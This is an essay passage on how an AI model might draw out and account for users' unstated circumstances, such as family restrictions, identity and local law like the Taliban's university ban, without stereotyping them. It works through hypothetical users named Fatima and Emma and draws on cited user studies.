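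Other users could safely disclose a restriction but don't see it as one. A woman who takes it for granted that her father decides where she lives may answer that nothing makes either job hard to take. She would more easily mention him if asked a concrete question, such as "Is there anyone you would need to ask before accepting?" Someone with a husband, a child or a joint mortgage might also say yes, so the assistant can ask everyone this. If she answers that she will ask her father, she has stated a circumstance, but she hasn't said that he would refuse or that she minds asking.

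Some users also don't know which facts matter. Kempermann and colleagues had 100 people per topic rank what they would be most likely to mention when asking for advice on health or money. Adding the top-ranked facts to a request still left the answers less safe for highly vulnerable users than for a generic user. A specific question can draw out a fact that the user wouldn't have thought to mention.

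People also disagree about the risks of telling an assistant who they are. In earlier research that Wohn and colleagues review, some autistic users felt they had to mention autism to get relevant advice, while others feared stigma or a data leak. In one test, a model replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who wrote "I'm an autistic dad," treating his identity as a misfortune.

An assistant could make the same mistake with Fatima if she writes that she is Muslim, even though she has not said that anyone restricts her. She may want it to consider prayer times or an interest-free loan, and it can ask her what to take into account.

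### What a system may use without asking

If a user says where she lives, the assistant should account for any legal restrictions there, which doesn't require guessing anything about her family. For example, the Taliban barred women from Afghanistan's universities in December 2022. If a woman writes that she lives in Kabul and asks about a degree, the assistant would be reckless not to mention the ban, and it should also tell her about online courses and scholarships abroad.

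The assistant should use only a location that the user has stated. Someone who says "I'm from Afghanistan" may have lived in Hamburg for twenty years, so the assistant should first ask where she lives now. It should also look up the current law, because restrictions change and its training text may be years old. Even the current law doesn't show what a particular family will tolerate. A woman's father may stop her from moving even though she has a legal right to, or he may help her get around a ban.

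Signs of danger in the user's own words also justify going beyond the question. If Fatima writes that her father checks her phone every night, or that she would have to leave while he was at work, the assistant should respond to that even though she asked only about pay, just as it should if Emma wrote the same thing.

A user's identity can still influence how the assistant reads such words. "My dad would kill me if I moved" is usually a figure of speech. If the assistant took it as a joke from Emma but as a threat from Fatima, it would be presuming that Fatima is restricted and might overlook a real danger to Emma. It could ask each woman whether she means that she would be in danger or that her father would be upset.
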